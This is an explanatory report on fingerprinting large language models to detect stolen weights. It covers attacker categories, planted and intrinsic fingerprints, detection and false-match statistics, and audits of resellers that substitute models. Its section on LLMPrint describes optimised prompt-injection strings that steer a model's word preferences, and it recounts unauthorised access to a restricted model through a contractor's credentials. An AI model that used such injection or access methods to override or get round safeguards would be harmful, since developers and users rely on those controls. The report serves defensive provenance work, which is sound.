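# Whether stolen frontier AI weights would surface where a fingerprint could be checked

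## What must happen before a stolen model can be identified

Model fingerprinting is a set of methods for telling whether one AI model is a copy of another. A developer records a property that its model has and unrelated models lack, then looks for that property in a model it suspects is a copy. This report covers large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

Even a good test works only if someone who knows the fingerprint can examine the suspect model, or at least query it. Nobody gets that chance if a government runs the stolen model on a closed network, and an employee who takes a copy may never show it to anyone. The stakes are highest for frontier models, the most capable of their time, but the evidence about them is nearly all indirect. No state theft of frontier weights seems to have been publicly confirmed, and in *Un responsable démocrate de premier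 plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a report for Reuters, Alper found few known cases of malicious actors stealing any model's weights.

### What a thief gets

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that store what the model has learned, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains. Running the model means putting text through a fixed series of calculations with those numbers. Anyone who has the weights file, the architecture (the layout of the calculations) and enough computer chips can run the model without the developer.

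Much of the public thinking about who might steal weights goes back to a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, which cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Those models are long outdated, but weights are worth stealing because nearly all the expense lies in producing them, and a thief avoids it. The architecture is a smaller obstacle, since a thief may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

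In an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, whose team wrote the study, explained how theft takes away a developer's control. A developer that sells access through its own servers can watch for misuse. It can't watch a copy that a thief runs elsewhere, and a little further training ("fine-tuning") removes the built-in safeguards. Once the copy is running elsewhere, anything that ties it to its developer has to be inside the copy.

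The developer may not know that its weights have been stolen. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so a thief could take weights and misuse them without anyone noticing, as SecurityWeek pointed out. According to RAND, most advanced persistent threats, which are well-resourced hacking groups that include state actors, stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them. A fingerprint match could therefore be the first sign of a theft as well as proof of it.

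People also use the word "theft" for distillation, which means training a new model on another model's outputs. In the best-known accusation, described in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, said that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI had together created more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and used them for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. If that is right, the three companies obtained many outputs but no weights. A distilled model imitates another model's behaviour but has its own weights. RAND includes distillation in its list of 38 ways to attack model weights because the list covers imitation as well as copying. The distinction matters for fingerprinting because comparing weights should detect a copied model but not a distilled one.

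Unauthorised use of a developer's service is different from theft of the model's weights. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in April 2026 a handful of people in a private Discord chat got into Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to a small group of companies, by using a contractor's access and guessing the model's location. Anthropic told CBS News that it had detected no compromise of its own systems (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*). Neither article reported that any weights had been taken, so there was no known copy to fingerprint.

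A thief can also steal know-how instead of the weights. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND paper, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write that stolen weights are useful at once, whereas a stolen training method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, though it can then improve one model after another. A model trained from scratch with a stolen method has its own weights, so the victim's fingerprint should not appear in it.

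### Fingerprints and levels of access

A planted fingerprint is a secret response or pattern that the developer trains into the model before any theft. For example, a developer could train its model to answer the nonsense phrase "seven lanterns under the ferry" with "the baker owes nothing". An unrelated model would be very unlikely to give that reply by chance, so anyone who knows the phrase can check a suspect model with a single question.

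An intrinsic fingerprint needs no preparation, because ordinary training gives each independently trained model distinctive weights and patterns of phrasing, either of which can identify it. *Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which reserves "fingerprint" for the intrinsic kind and calls planted marks "watermarks", notes that planting a mark takes extra training, can reduce the model's quality, and is too late for a model that is already out. A thief who takes an unfinished version from the training servers may get one without the planted mark, but the developer can still work out an intrinsic fingerprint after the theft if it has kept the same version.

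What a tester can do with either kind depends on how much of the suspect model is in view:

- **File access** (white-box access in the technical literature). The tester holds the suspect model's weights and can set them beside the original's, layer by layer.
- **Probability access** (grey-box). The tester sends text and sees the probabilities that the model gives to possible next words: after "The capital of France is", say, 0.93 for "Paris" and 0.02 for "located". A close copy should give nearly the same figures. An unrelated model would give others, even if it too went on to print "Paris".
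- **Text-only access** (black-box). The tester sees "Paris" and nothing more.

Each step down the list loses information. Shao and colleagues explain part of the loss using the smallest unit of a neural network, which computes Y = f(WX + K) from an input X. Here W is a weight, K is a constant and f is a nonlinear function. The usual choices of f map strongly negative values to almost zero, so quite different weights can give practically the same output. A language model stacks a vast number of these units, and much of what made the weights distinctive is lost by the time the model's reply appears as text.

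Text-only tests make up for this by using many questions or carefully chosen ones. The tester can send the same set of questions to both models and compare the style of the replies. Or the developer can search its own model for odd question-and-answer pairs that only that model and its descendants reproduce. These pairs work much like the nonsense phrase, but the developer doesn't have to plant them. Shao and colleagues cite earlier work in which tests on the weights were nearly perfect and tests on replies were less reliable.

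### How a stolen model could surface

A stolen model surfaces when an outsider can at least send it text and read the replies. This could happen through four exposure routes, which differ in how much they let the outsider see.

Someone may publish the files, which would give everyone, including the developer, permanent access to them. In 2024, RAND knew of at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had leaked irreversibly.

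The holder may sell access through a commercial API (application programming interface), a paid service to which other companies' software sends text. This normally gives the tester text-only access, or probability access if the seller chooses to return probabilities. The tester needs an account and must stay within the seller's limits. Shao and colleagues design their method for these conditions, in which the number of questions is capped and the tester cannot see the raw scores behind the probabilities.

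A product such as a chatbot or an office assistant also gives testers text-only access, often of a more limited kind. The maker's hidden instructions and filters can alter what goes into and comes out of the model, and a product that only summarises invoices may not let a tester enter a nonsense phrase. Software that runs on the customer's own machine is an exception, because it has to include the weights in some form.

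Intelligence collection is the hardest to classify. An agent who copies the files from the thief's network gains file access. An intercepted message in which two officials discuss a stolen model may establish the theft, but it provides nothing to test, so it does not count as surfacing in the sense used here. Even an agency that has the files needs the developer's fingerprint or the developer's help to run a comparison, and asking for either reveals something about what the agency has collected.

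The first three routes all depend on the holder, or someone close to the holder, exposing the model to strangers. Fingerprinting research tends to assume this has already happened. Shao and colleagues, for example, assume an adversary who deploys the illicit copy commercially and an auditor who can query it. This is reasonable for a copyright dispute, but if a thief keeps the model on a closed network, an auditor would first need a way to query it.

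### Who might hold the copy

The thieves that matter most for this question are an intelligence service, a company with ties to a state, an insider at the developer, and a criminal group. RAND ranks attackers from OC1 to OC5 by "operational capacity", the effort they can put into a single operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduced the definitions unchanged in 2026.

| Category | Comparable effort | Budget for the operation | Typical actors |
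|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with far fewer resources and much better access | Up to $1 million | Criminal hacker groups, industrial espionage organisations, disgruntled employees |
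| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year, with state resources | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

An intelligence service belongs in OC4, or in OC5 when its government wants the weights badly enough. RAND put criminal groups and insiders together in OC3, although they have little in common, because defending against either takes a comparable investment. State-linked companies have no separate category. A company that runs its own spies resembles the industrial espionage organisations in OC3, but if it receives weights from an intelligence service, the theft belongs in OC4 or OC5.

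The experts RAND consulted for its ratings agreed fairly well about what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do, but much less about OC4 and OC5 attackers, whose abilities matter more for this question. They thought eight of the 38 attack methods were probably out of reach for anyone below OC4, and they came to agree that insiders are a serious risk.

The scale also measures only the ability to break in. Whether the weights surface depends on what happens to them afterwards, and more on who ends up running the copy than on who took it. A criminal gang could sell the weights to a ministry, and an insider could carry a copy to a foreign start-up. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports a case in which such roles may have overlapped. In October 2026, US authorities announced charges against an OpenAI engineer for hiding an audio recorder in an executive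 conference room. The engineer was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him for a new AI venture. The reported charge concerns the recorder, not any weights.

### The chain of conditions

For a fingerprint to identify a stolen model, the copy has to surface, somebody with the fingerprint has to test it, and the test has to recognise it. The probability of the whole is a product:

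P(identified) = P(surfaces) × P(tested, if surfaced) × P(test succeeds, if tested)

The second and third factors are each conditional on the events before them, so the formula holds even if the events are not independent. It must specify a time span, because a copy that stays hidden for three years may turn up in the fifth year, when its developer has perhaps stopped looking.

Some invented numbers show how the chain behaves. Let a stolen model have a 10% chance of surfacing within the period, let half of the surfaced copies undergo a test, and let the test recognise 95% of the true copies that it meets. Then

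0.10 × 0.50 × 0.95 = 0.0475,

or a little under one theft in twenty. Replacing the test with a perfect one raises the result only to 0.05. Doubling the chance of surfacing, with the original test, raises it to 0.095, and so does testing every copy that surfaces.

Raising the probability of one step from p to 1 multiplies the overall chance of identification by 1/p. With these numbers, perfect tests would multiply that chance by about 1.05, testing every surfaced copy would multiply it by 2, and making every stolen copy surface would multiply it by 10. The real values might be quite different, but as long as surfacing is the least likely of the three events, improving it could raise the overall chance the most.

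The second and third factors depend on how the model surfaced. Published files attract attention and allow the strongest tests, whereas a copy inside a minor product may do neither. A fuller calculation multiplies the factors for each route and adds the results. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the 10% chance of surfacing divides into 2% for published files and 8% for products. Testers examine 90% of the published copies and recognise 99% of those, which gives 0.02 × 0.90 × 0.99 ≈ 0.018. They examine 40% of the copies in products and recognise 80% of those, which gives 0.08 × 0.40 × 0.80 ≈ 0.026. The total is about 0.043. In this example, published files account for a fifth of the surfacing but about two fifths of the identifications, so a single figure for P(surfaces) omits differences between routes that affect the chance of identification.

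Changing one factor can also change the others. A thief who believes that fingerprint tests work has a reason to keep the copy off the market, or to alter it before anyone else can query it. Better tests could therefore lower P(surfaces), and the gain from a perfect test might be even smaller than the increase from 0.0475 to 0.05.

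## Controlled experiments on fingerprint tests

Researchers can measure only the last factor in the chain, the chance that a test recognises a copy, in a laboratory. They collect open-weight models, whose developers publish the files, and versions that other people have modified. Then they run the test on pairs of models whose history they know. The detection rate is the share of related pairs that the test reports as related, and the false-match rate is the share of unrelated pairs that it wrongly reports as related.

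Nearly every test produces a similarity score, and the tester chooses a threshold above which two models count as related. A lower threshold detects more copies but also wrongly flags more unrelated models. To make tests comparable, researchers often pick the threshold that gives a 1% false-match rate and report how many related pairs score above it.

### Comparing the files

The simplest test with file access treats the weights of each model as one long list of numbers, a and b, and computes their cosine similarity:

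cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result is 1 if the lists are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Separately trained models start from different random numbers, so they should score near 0 even when they are equally good at the same tasks.

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, tested a fingerprint comparison on models from seven families, including Llama, Qwen and Mistral. Scores averaged 0.906 for related pairs and 0.034 for unrelated pairs. Code Llama, which is Llama 2 trained on another 500 billion tokens, still scored 0.53 against Llama 2. At a threshold of 0.5, the comparison identified 91.7% of related pairs with no false matches. It could not handle quantised versions, which store the weights at lower precision.

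Other tests compare summaries of the weight matrices instead of every weight. *SELF* (2025) uses singular values and eigenvalues, which describe how a matrix stretches its input. Unrelated models may look somewhat similar under any such summary, so testers have to measure how similar they are. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) cites evidence that the weights of models with the same architecture drift towards a common pattern.

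A different kind of file-based test runs the model and records its internal representations, the lists of numbers that each layer of calculations passes to the next. REEF, an earlier test of this kind, sends 200 questions to both models and scores how similarly the two sets of representations are arranged, from 0 to 1. Tang and colleagues found two problems. First, the formula is biased when the representations are long and the questions few. Two sets of random numbers, each with 200 samples of length 8,192, scored 0.976, while a corrected formula gave 0.001. Second, even with the correction, seven unrelated models scored between 0.61 and 0.80 against one another, above REEF's usual cut-off of 0.5. When the researchers replaced the trained weights with random ones, the average fell from 0.69 to 0.46, so training seems to make models' representations more alike, probably because the models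 learn from similar text. In the main experiment, REEF wrongly matched all 672 unrelated pairs at the 0.5 cut-off.

Their own test, TrFP, measures how the representation changes on its way through the model. If h₀ is the representation before the first layer and hₗ the one after l layers, the test computes three quantities for every question at every layer:

- the size of the change relative to what came in, ρₗ = ‖hₗ₊₁ − hₗ‖ / ‖hₗ‖
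- the difference from the layer before, δₗ = ρₗ − ρₗ₋₁
- the distance from the starting point, eₗ = ‖hₗ₊₁ − h₀‖

It puts these on a common scale, matches the two models' layers by relative depth, and averages the cosine similarities. Two unrelated models can end up with similar representations, but each layer's weights determine the steps in between, and those steps seem to differ more.

### Comparing word probabilities

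*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, by Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), introduces LLMPrint, an intrinsic fingerprint that works with access to a model's output probabilities or to its text alone. Prompt injection means writing text that makes a model drop its normal behaviour and do something else. LLMPrint uses it harmlessly, to make the model prefer one word of a pair to the other.

Suppose the pair is "copper" and "violin". A search program takes the instruction "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary", adds a string of characters to the end, and keeps changing the string to minimise

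L = −log σ(z⁺ − z⁻) + α|z⁺ − z⁻| + β max(0, log Σ exp(zₖ) − z⁺)

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the model's raw scores for "copper" and "violin", σ is a function that turns a difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1, the sum runs over all other words, and α and β are weightings. The first term rewards a preference for "copper". The second keeps the preference slight, so that an unrelated model could easily have the opposite one. The third keeps all other words unlikely, so that small changes to the model don't push both words out of contention.

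The developer repeats this for about 300 pairs and records which word gets the higher probability each time. To test a suspect, it sends the same 300 prompts, reads the two probabilities and counts how many results match. The test took 14 seconds in the experiment. The researchers tried it on 463 further-trained and 230 quantised versions of five models. The copies it missed had often lost much of their general ability. For example, the missed versions of one Mistral model scored about 20% lower on a standard benchmark.

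A planted fingerprint can use probabilities too. In *EverTracer*, Xu, Han and Xing (2025) trained each of four models, with 7 to 8 billion weights, on 100 ordinary news texts, then looked for signs of memorisation. The tester compares the probability that the suspect model assigns to each text with the probabilities it assigns to slightly reworded versions. A model that has memorised a text gives it a markedly higher probability than the rewordings, which should not happen if the text is merely predictable. The tester corrects for any remaining effect of predictability by using a reference model trained on similar articles.

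When the threshold let through at most 5% of unseen texts, the test identified 97% to 100% of the planted ones. Those percentages count texts, not models, so they don't give a false-match rate in the sense used here. Still, an unmarked model should produce only about five hits per hundred texts, far fewer than a marked one.

### Working from the replies

When a service hides its probabilities, a tester can estimate them by repeating prompts. The text-only version of LLMPrint sends each prompt 100 times and counts which word comes up more often. The run used 300 prompts, for a total of 30,000 queries, and took about 28 minutes. A commercial service might limit or notice that much traffic.

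Shao and colleagues allowed themselves only 200 queries. Their method, ZeroPrint, starts from the unit described earlier, Y = f(WX + K), in which the function f squeezes out information about the weight W. The gradient, or rate at which the output changes with the input, is

D = dY/dX = W f′(WX + K)

Here W also appears outside the function. For a single unit, and under a simplifying approximation, the researchers prove that the gradient carries at least four times as much information about W as the output does. Nobody can compute the gradient of a whole model without its files, but a tester can estimate it by changing a question slightly and observing how the reply changes. Mathematicians call this a "zeroth-order" estimate because it uses only outputs. In practice:

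1. The tester asks the model to complete two unfinished pieces of computer code.
2. The tester makes four variants of each request by replacing some words with words of similar meaning.
3. The model receives each of the ten requests 20 times.
4. A separate program turns requests and replies into lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar meanings, and averages the lists for repeated replies.
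5. A regression finds the matrix J that best fits Δy ≈ JΔx, where Δx is the change in the request and Δy the change in the reply. The average of the two matrices is the fingerprint.
6. The tester computes the correlation between the suspect's fingerprint and the original's.

The estimate differs greatly from the gradient in the theorem because it passes through random replies and a second program. Increasing the queries from four variants per request to 14 raised the chance that a related pair scored higher than an unrelated one from 72% to 78%, compared with 50% for guessing.

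*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests whether one model derives from another by comparing their wrong answers to exam questions, since good models share the right answers but their mistakes are more individual. From 3,000 multiple-choice questions, the method selects 40 on which the developer's model gives the same wrong answer when the options are reordered, prefers that answer by a clear margin, and rarely shares it with an unrelated model. The tester asks the suspect model each question in four different option orders, 160 queries in all, and counts how often it repeats the developer's model's mistakes. In one example, the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as its parent on 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated Qwen model did so on 10, the number expected from guessing among four options. With 40 questions picked at random, the chat version matched the parent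 on 32 and the unrelated model matched it on 21.

A planted fingerprint gives a tester who sees only a model's text something more specific to look for. In Xu, Tian and colleagues' *KinGuard* (2026), the developer trains the model on more than 300 short texts about six invented members of two families. The tester sends the model the first half of a text and measures how many word sequences its continuation shares with the real second half. The final score is the chance that the model's continuation matches the original more closely for a planted text than for an ordinary control text, so 50% means no sign of a fingerprint.

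All three models tested, again of 7 to 8 billion weights, scored 100% immediately after their fingerprints were planted. After further training on three public datasets, they scored between 62% and 100%. An unmarked model scored 55%, so the lowest-scoring marked model was barely distinguishable from it. The study reports results for only one unmarked model, too few to determine what score should count as a match.

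### Detection rates, and why they disagree

The table gives the results that count models or pairs of models. "B" stands for billions of weights.

| Test and experimenters | Access | Models | Detection rate | False-match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrFP, Tang and colleagues | Files | 56 models, 1.7B–14B | 100% | 0 of 672 pairs |
| REEF, Shao and colleagues | Files | 149 versions, 1.1B–14B | 63.4% | 1% |
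| LLMPrint, Hu and colleagues | Probabilities | 693 versions of five models, 0.135B–8B | 87.5%–96.7% | Up to 0.6% |
| LLMPrint, Hu and colleagues | Text only | Same 693 versions | 81.2%–98.4% | Up to 1.5% |
| Stemma, Zhang and colleagues | Text only | 56 models, 1.7B–14B | 87.8% | 1% |
| ZeroPrint, Shao and colleagues | Text only | 149 versions, 1.1B–14B | 36.6% | 1% |
| ZeroPrint, Zhang and colleagues | Text only | 56 models, 1.7B–14B | 19.4% | 1% |
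| LLMPrint, Zhang and colleagues | Text only | 56 models, 1.7B–14B | 7.1% | 1% |

The 149 versions come from LeafBench, a collection built for comparing fingerprint tests. It covers seven original models and what people commonly do to them, including fine-tuning, merging two models, distillation and adding instructions. The LeafBench study is the earlier work that found tests on weights nearly perfect and text-only tests less reliable. Shao and colleagues found a similar gap. Four older text-only tests detected 23% to 33% of related pairs and ZeroPrint did slightly better, but all five stayed well below REEF, which had access to the model files. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that comparing weights directly also avoids the need for carefully written prompts and random sampling of replies.

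Stemma suggests that much of the gap came from poor questions. Zhang and colleagues tested it on a collection designed like that of Tang and colleagues, with seven groups of models, 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones. Stemma detected 87.8% of the related pairs using text alone, while TrFP detected 100% using the files. This gap is much smaller than the one on LeafBench.

In the bottom row of the table, LLMPrint detected more than four copies in five when its inventors tested it, but one in fourteen when Zhang and colleagues did. This result is harder to explain, but formatting is part of the reason. A chat model normally receives each question in a template that marks who is speaking, while a base model (one without chat training) continues raw text. If the developer prepares its fingerprint on a base model and the suspect adds a template, the older text-only tests do little better than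 chance. When Zhang and colleagues sent raw text to every model, the best of the older tests detected 81.6% of related pairs and Stemma detected 89.8%.

But formatting can't be the whole explanation, because LLMPrint detected only 14.3% even when the developer's model was a chat model. Researchers also have more reason to tune their own method than a competitor's. Until someone without a method to promote repeats these comparisons, it seems safer to treat a published text-only rate as the test's performance under conditions its inventors chose.

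### Copies and distilled imitations

A distilled model, or "student", is trained to reply like its "teacher". Similar replies alone therefore can't show whether somebody copied the teacher's weights or trained a student on its answers. Zhang and colleagues count a distilled model as related to its source, so a match from Stemma could result from either.

Comparing weights can distinguish a copy of a model from a model trained on its replies, because that training does not move the student's billions of weights to the teacher's values. For example, DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, one of the five models that Hu and colleagues used, by training a small Qwen model on replies from its own R1. A comparison of weights should link the resulting model to Qwen, where its weights came from, and not to R1.

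A close match between weights can also mean that both models descend from the same open model. A developer that trained its model from scratch can rule this out.

Internal representations are weaker evidence. If ordinary models develop similar representations because they are trained on similar text, a student model trained on its teacher's replies may well resemble its teacher even more closely. TrFP might avoid this problem, but its perfect result doesn't show this, because Tang and colleagues also counted distilled versions as related.

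With text-only access, the best evidence is a planted secret that nobody would find by chance. A distilled student model learns from the teacher's replies to questions its makers asked. If none of them asked about seven lanterns under the ferry, the answer about the baker was never in the training data, and a suspect model that gives it probably uses the stolen weights. The argument is strongest for a nonsense phrase that the developer has never used in public. Invented family histories might come up in ordinary conversation, and *KinGuard* tested robustness to further training, altered prompts and merging, but not distillation. Intrinsic quirks are a harder case because a student might learn some of them along with the teacher's general habits.

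### False matches in a large search

A developer looking for a stolen copy may have no particular suspect and may want to test every service it can reach. Suppose it tests 500 unrelated services. The expected number of false matches is the number of services times the false-match rate:

- at 1%, 500 × 0.01 = 5
- at one in a million, 500 × 0.000001 = 0.0005

With a 1% false-match rate and 500 services that don't run the stolen model, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. If one more service does run the stolen model and the test has Stemma's detection rate of 87.8%, the developer can expect 0.88 true matches and 5 false ones, so any given match has only about a 15% chance of being the stolen copy. With a false-match rate of one in a million and the same detection rate, that chance exceeds 99.9%. Zhang and colleagues warn against accusing a company on Stemma's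 score alone. A test with a 1% false-match rate can still reduce 501 candidates to about six, which the developer can examine by other means.

Requiring several secret responses lowers the rate of false matches. If an unrelated model gives each response by chance with probability q, and the responses are independent, it gives all k with probability qᵏ. With q = 0.01, requiring three responses lowers the rate to 0.01³, or one in a million.

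A test that requires every response can miss a modified copy that has lost some of them. If each secret has an 80% chance of surviving, all three survive in only 51% of copies. Planting more secrets than the test requires works better. With ten secrets and a requirement of at least five, a copy has about a 99.4% chance of passing, and an unrelated model has about a 1 in 40 million chance.

Hu and colleagues point out that unrelated models can agree on some prompts because they trained on the same text or have similar architectures. If the 300 preferences were independent coin flips, an unrelated model would match about 150 of them, give or take 9, and 200 matches would be practically impossible. The researchers instead run the prompts on models known to be unrelated and set the threshold a chosen number of standard deviations above those models' average.

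According to *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026), most methods use thresholds found by experiment, or classifiers trained on examples, and lack statistical guarantees. Experiments this small can't establish very low error rates. If a test makes no errors in n independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). TrFP made no errors on 672 pairs of models, so its true error rate could still be as high as 0.45%, or about two false matches among 500 services. The real uncertainty is larger, because the 672 pairs reuse the same 56 models and so aren't independent. Showing an error rate of one in a million this way would take about three million unrelated models, far more than anyone has trained from scratch.

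A developer can calculate the false-match rate of a planted fingerprint without testing any unrelated models. Suppose the developer draws each secret answer at random from a list of 100 words. The draw doesn't depend on what an unrelated model would answer, so each of that model's answers has at most a 1% chance of matching, and the matches are independent of each other. This holds even if the model gives some answers much more often than others. The calculation fails if the secrets leak, because another company's model could then learn them from the internet. It also doesn't work for an intrinsic fingerprint, which the developer finds in the model rather than choosing at random.

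### Conditions the experiments leave out

None of these experiments used a frontier model. The main comparisons used models with at most 14 billion weights, although Hu and colleagues also report strong results for one with 20 billion. Tang and colleagues calculated how much storage a TrFP fingerprint would need for Kimi K2, an open model with about a trillion weights, but did not test whether the fingerprint would identify a copy. There is no obvious reason why larger models should be less distinctive, and they have more weights that could differ. Images may be a bigger problem than size, because *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that file-based tests designed for text models had little success with models that also process images, as frontier models do.

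The suspect models were also easier to reach than most commercial services. Testers usually knew which model they were querying and which format it expected. Real services may use filters and hidden instructions (a "system prompt"), look things up before answering, and call other software. Zhang and colleagues tested some of these conditions by running seven chat models with eleven variations each, including different system prompts, retrieved documents and settings for randomness. Stemma detected 93.5% of the related pairs at a 1% false-match rate. Hu and colleagues placed two filters in front of a Llama model to catch injected prompts. One filter let through 95% of the fingerprint prompts and the other 81%, and text-only detection of further-trained copies fell from 94.4% to 92.2% at worst.

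The researchers tested those variations one at a time, on models they ran themselves. A service that combines several could leave a tester with no usable replies. Determined modification can also weaken some fingerprints, and the Stemma results assume that nobody has attempted it.

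## Audits of AI services in operation

Researchers have also tested commercial services run by others. They usually wanted to know whether a service runs the model it advertises, since a seller can charge for an expensive model and run a cheap one. Someone looking for stolen weights would instead check whether a service that advertises its own model, or doesn't name one, is running somebody else's. Similar measurements can help with both questions, but none of the audits described here looked for or reported a theft.

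Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* that a fingerprint should survive further training, whereas an audit of a seller should detect any change to the model. A thief who fine-tuned a stolen model could therefore escape an audit of this kind, which would correctly report that the model is not identical to the original. Their test compares a service's replies with those of an authentic copy that the auditor runs locally. For a closed model, only the developer and its hosting partners have such a copy, so the developer can run tests that outside researchers can't.

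### Shadow APIs

A shadow API is an unauthorised reseller's service that claims to give access to a known model, often in countries where the model's developer doesn't sell. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the first systematic audit of these services. It includes a service only if the service sells access on its own credentials and does not disclose where it sends customers' requests. This excludes OpenRouter, a platform that offers many companies' models through one account and discloses its suppliers.

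The team found the services through other researchers' code. Among 2,113 papers with published code from two 2024 conferences, they identified 92 projects that used a language model API, 21 of which used a shadow API. They then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for those services' web addresses, found more addresses in the resulting code, and repeated the search until nothing new appeared. In total, they found 17 services used in 187 papers. Individuals who gave no transparent information about their identity ran 15 of the 17, and four had closed by the time of writing.

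The researchers then tested three services, choosing them for their popularity, public access and range of models. They tried eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on each, which made 24 endpoints (an endpoint here is one model offered by one service). Between September and December 2025 they collected four kinds of evidence:

- LLMmap, an existing fingerprint test, sends prepared questions, converts the replies into numbers, and finds the nearest entry in a database of known models.
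- Model Equality Testing (MET) checks statistically whether the service's replies differ from the official ones. It doesn't name the model that produced them.
- Benchmarks measured performance in mathematics, science, medicine and law, and responses to harmful requests.
- Response times and token counts showed how steadily each service behaved.

LLMmap misidentified the model at 11 of the 24 endpoints. It correctly identified the model at three others, but their replies were over 25% further from the model's database entry than the official service's replies were. MET found a difference in 40 of 66 comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly through the audited services and 83.82% through Google's own service.

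Some of the 11 failures are more suspicious than others. One service's GPT-4o mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and did much worse than the official version in mathematics. The same service's GPT-5 mini resembled GPT-5, a larger model from the same company that a seller would have little reason to substitute. The other two services' versions of GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, which has only 9 billion weights, but they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 in a mathematics competition.

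Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that a substitute may perform as well as the advertised model on standard tasks. It seems more likely that LLMmap was wrong to match the replies to GLM-4-9B, because such a small model should fall much further behind GPT-5 in competition mathematics. The replies were also 20.9 and 23.5 from the GLM-4-9B entry, while the official GPT-5 was only 13.1 from its own entry. LLMmap picks the nearest entry even when nothing in the database is close. If a thief deployed an unreleased model, only its developer would have the entry needed to identify it.

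The researchers checked LLMmap and MET on six endpoints they had set up themselves, three serving the claimed model and three serving a substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of cases where the claimed model was served and missed 5% of substitutions. MET wrongly flagged 4.67% and missed 18.67%.

LLMmap recognised Gemini 2.5 Flash on all three services, even though its medical and legal exam scores had collapsed. The researchers conjecture that the services ran the real model but saved money by reducing the reasoning it does before answering. A thief might do the same, so poor exam scores don't rule out a stolen copy.

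Even a correct match doesn't show that a shadow API holds the weights, because the easiest way to supply genuine replies is to buy them from the developer and resell them. The developer can check for resale because a forwarded question has to reach its own servers or those of an authorised host. If it sends the service a question that nobody has asked before, receives the fingerprinted answer, and finds the question in neither its own records nor its hosts', a copy somewhere else probably produced the answer. An outside auditor can't make this check without access to those records.

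### Relay platforms and agent services

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) audited relay platforms, which also stand between customers and models, with questions about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. For example, a model might always say that an obscure railway station opened in 1887. The date may be wrong, but it still helps identify the model if other models tend to give different dates. The researchers collected 105 to 681 such questions for each of 16 models, keeping only those the model answered consistently.

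They then asked the reference model the questions again and estimated how often it contradicts its recorded answers. Call the upper limit of that estimate p₀. If a suspect service gives k different answers to n questions, the test computes

P(X ≥ k), where X ~ Binomial(n, p₀)

The audit calculates the probability of at least k differences if the service runs the reference model and contradicts it at the rate p₀. It flags the service if this probability is below 5%. Claude Opus 4.6 contradicted itself 4.3% of the time. Answers from one platform differed from the reference model's at the same rate, while those from another differed 47.9% of the time.

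In controlled trials, the test caught all 155 substitutions that would make commercial sense and raised no false alarms when the researchers compared each of the 16 models with itself. On six real platforms, it flagged 7 of 28 endpoints, six of which sold Claude models. Two of the seven were close to the threshold. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices, and the test flagged the cheaper version on five of them and the more expensive version on one. A flag means the answers differ from the official service's answers by more than normal variation would explain. It doesn't identify which model produced the answers or why they differ.

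A search for stolen weights would look for an endpoint with an unfamiliar name that makes the same mistakes as the developer's model. But unrelated models also agree on the test questions fairly often. In a comparison of four models, the others matched the reference model's answers 44% to 79% of the time, while the reference matched itself 84% to 93% of the time. Fine-tuning a stolen copy could change some of its answers and narrow that gap. The main trials compared whole models with one another, so they don't show how many answers a fine-tuned copy would keep.

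Some agent services, which use a language model to operate other software, return only the action the model chose, such as sending an email, without any accompanying text. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identifies the model from its choice of tools. The tester offers several tools that do the same job, such as Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo for email, and records which one the model picks. Repeating 20 such tasks 50 times each takes 1,000 queries. The test distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 open models and raised no false alarms when comparing a model with itself. It also told nine closed OpenAI models apart.

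The study also shows that text-based tests can easily flag an honest service. Operators often add hidden instructions to their customers' requests, and 44% of 75 OpenRouter endpoints returned token counts that did not fit the model's official template. The researchers added instructions of three lengths to five models without changing their weights. MET wrongly reported a different model in 10 of the 15 cases, and AgentProv did so in one. Adding a single space caused MET to make the same error for three of the five models.

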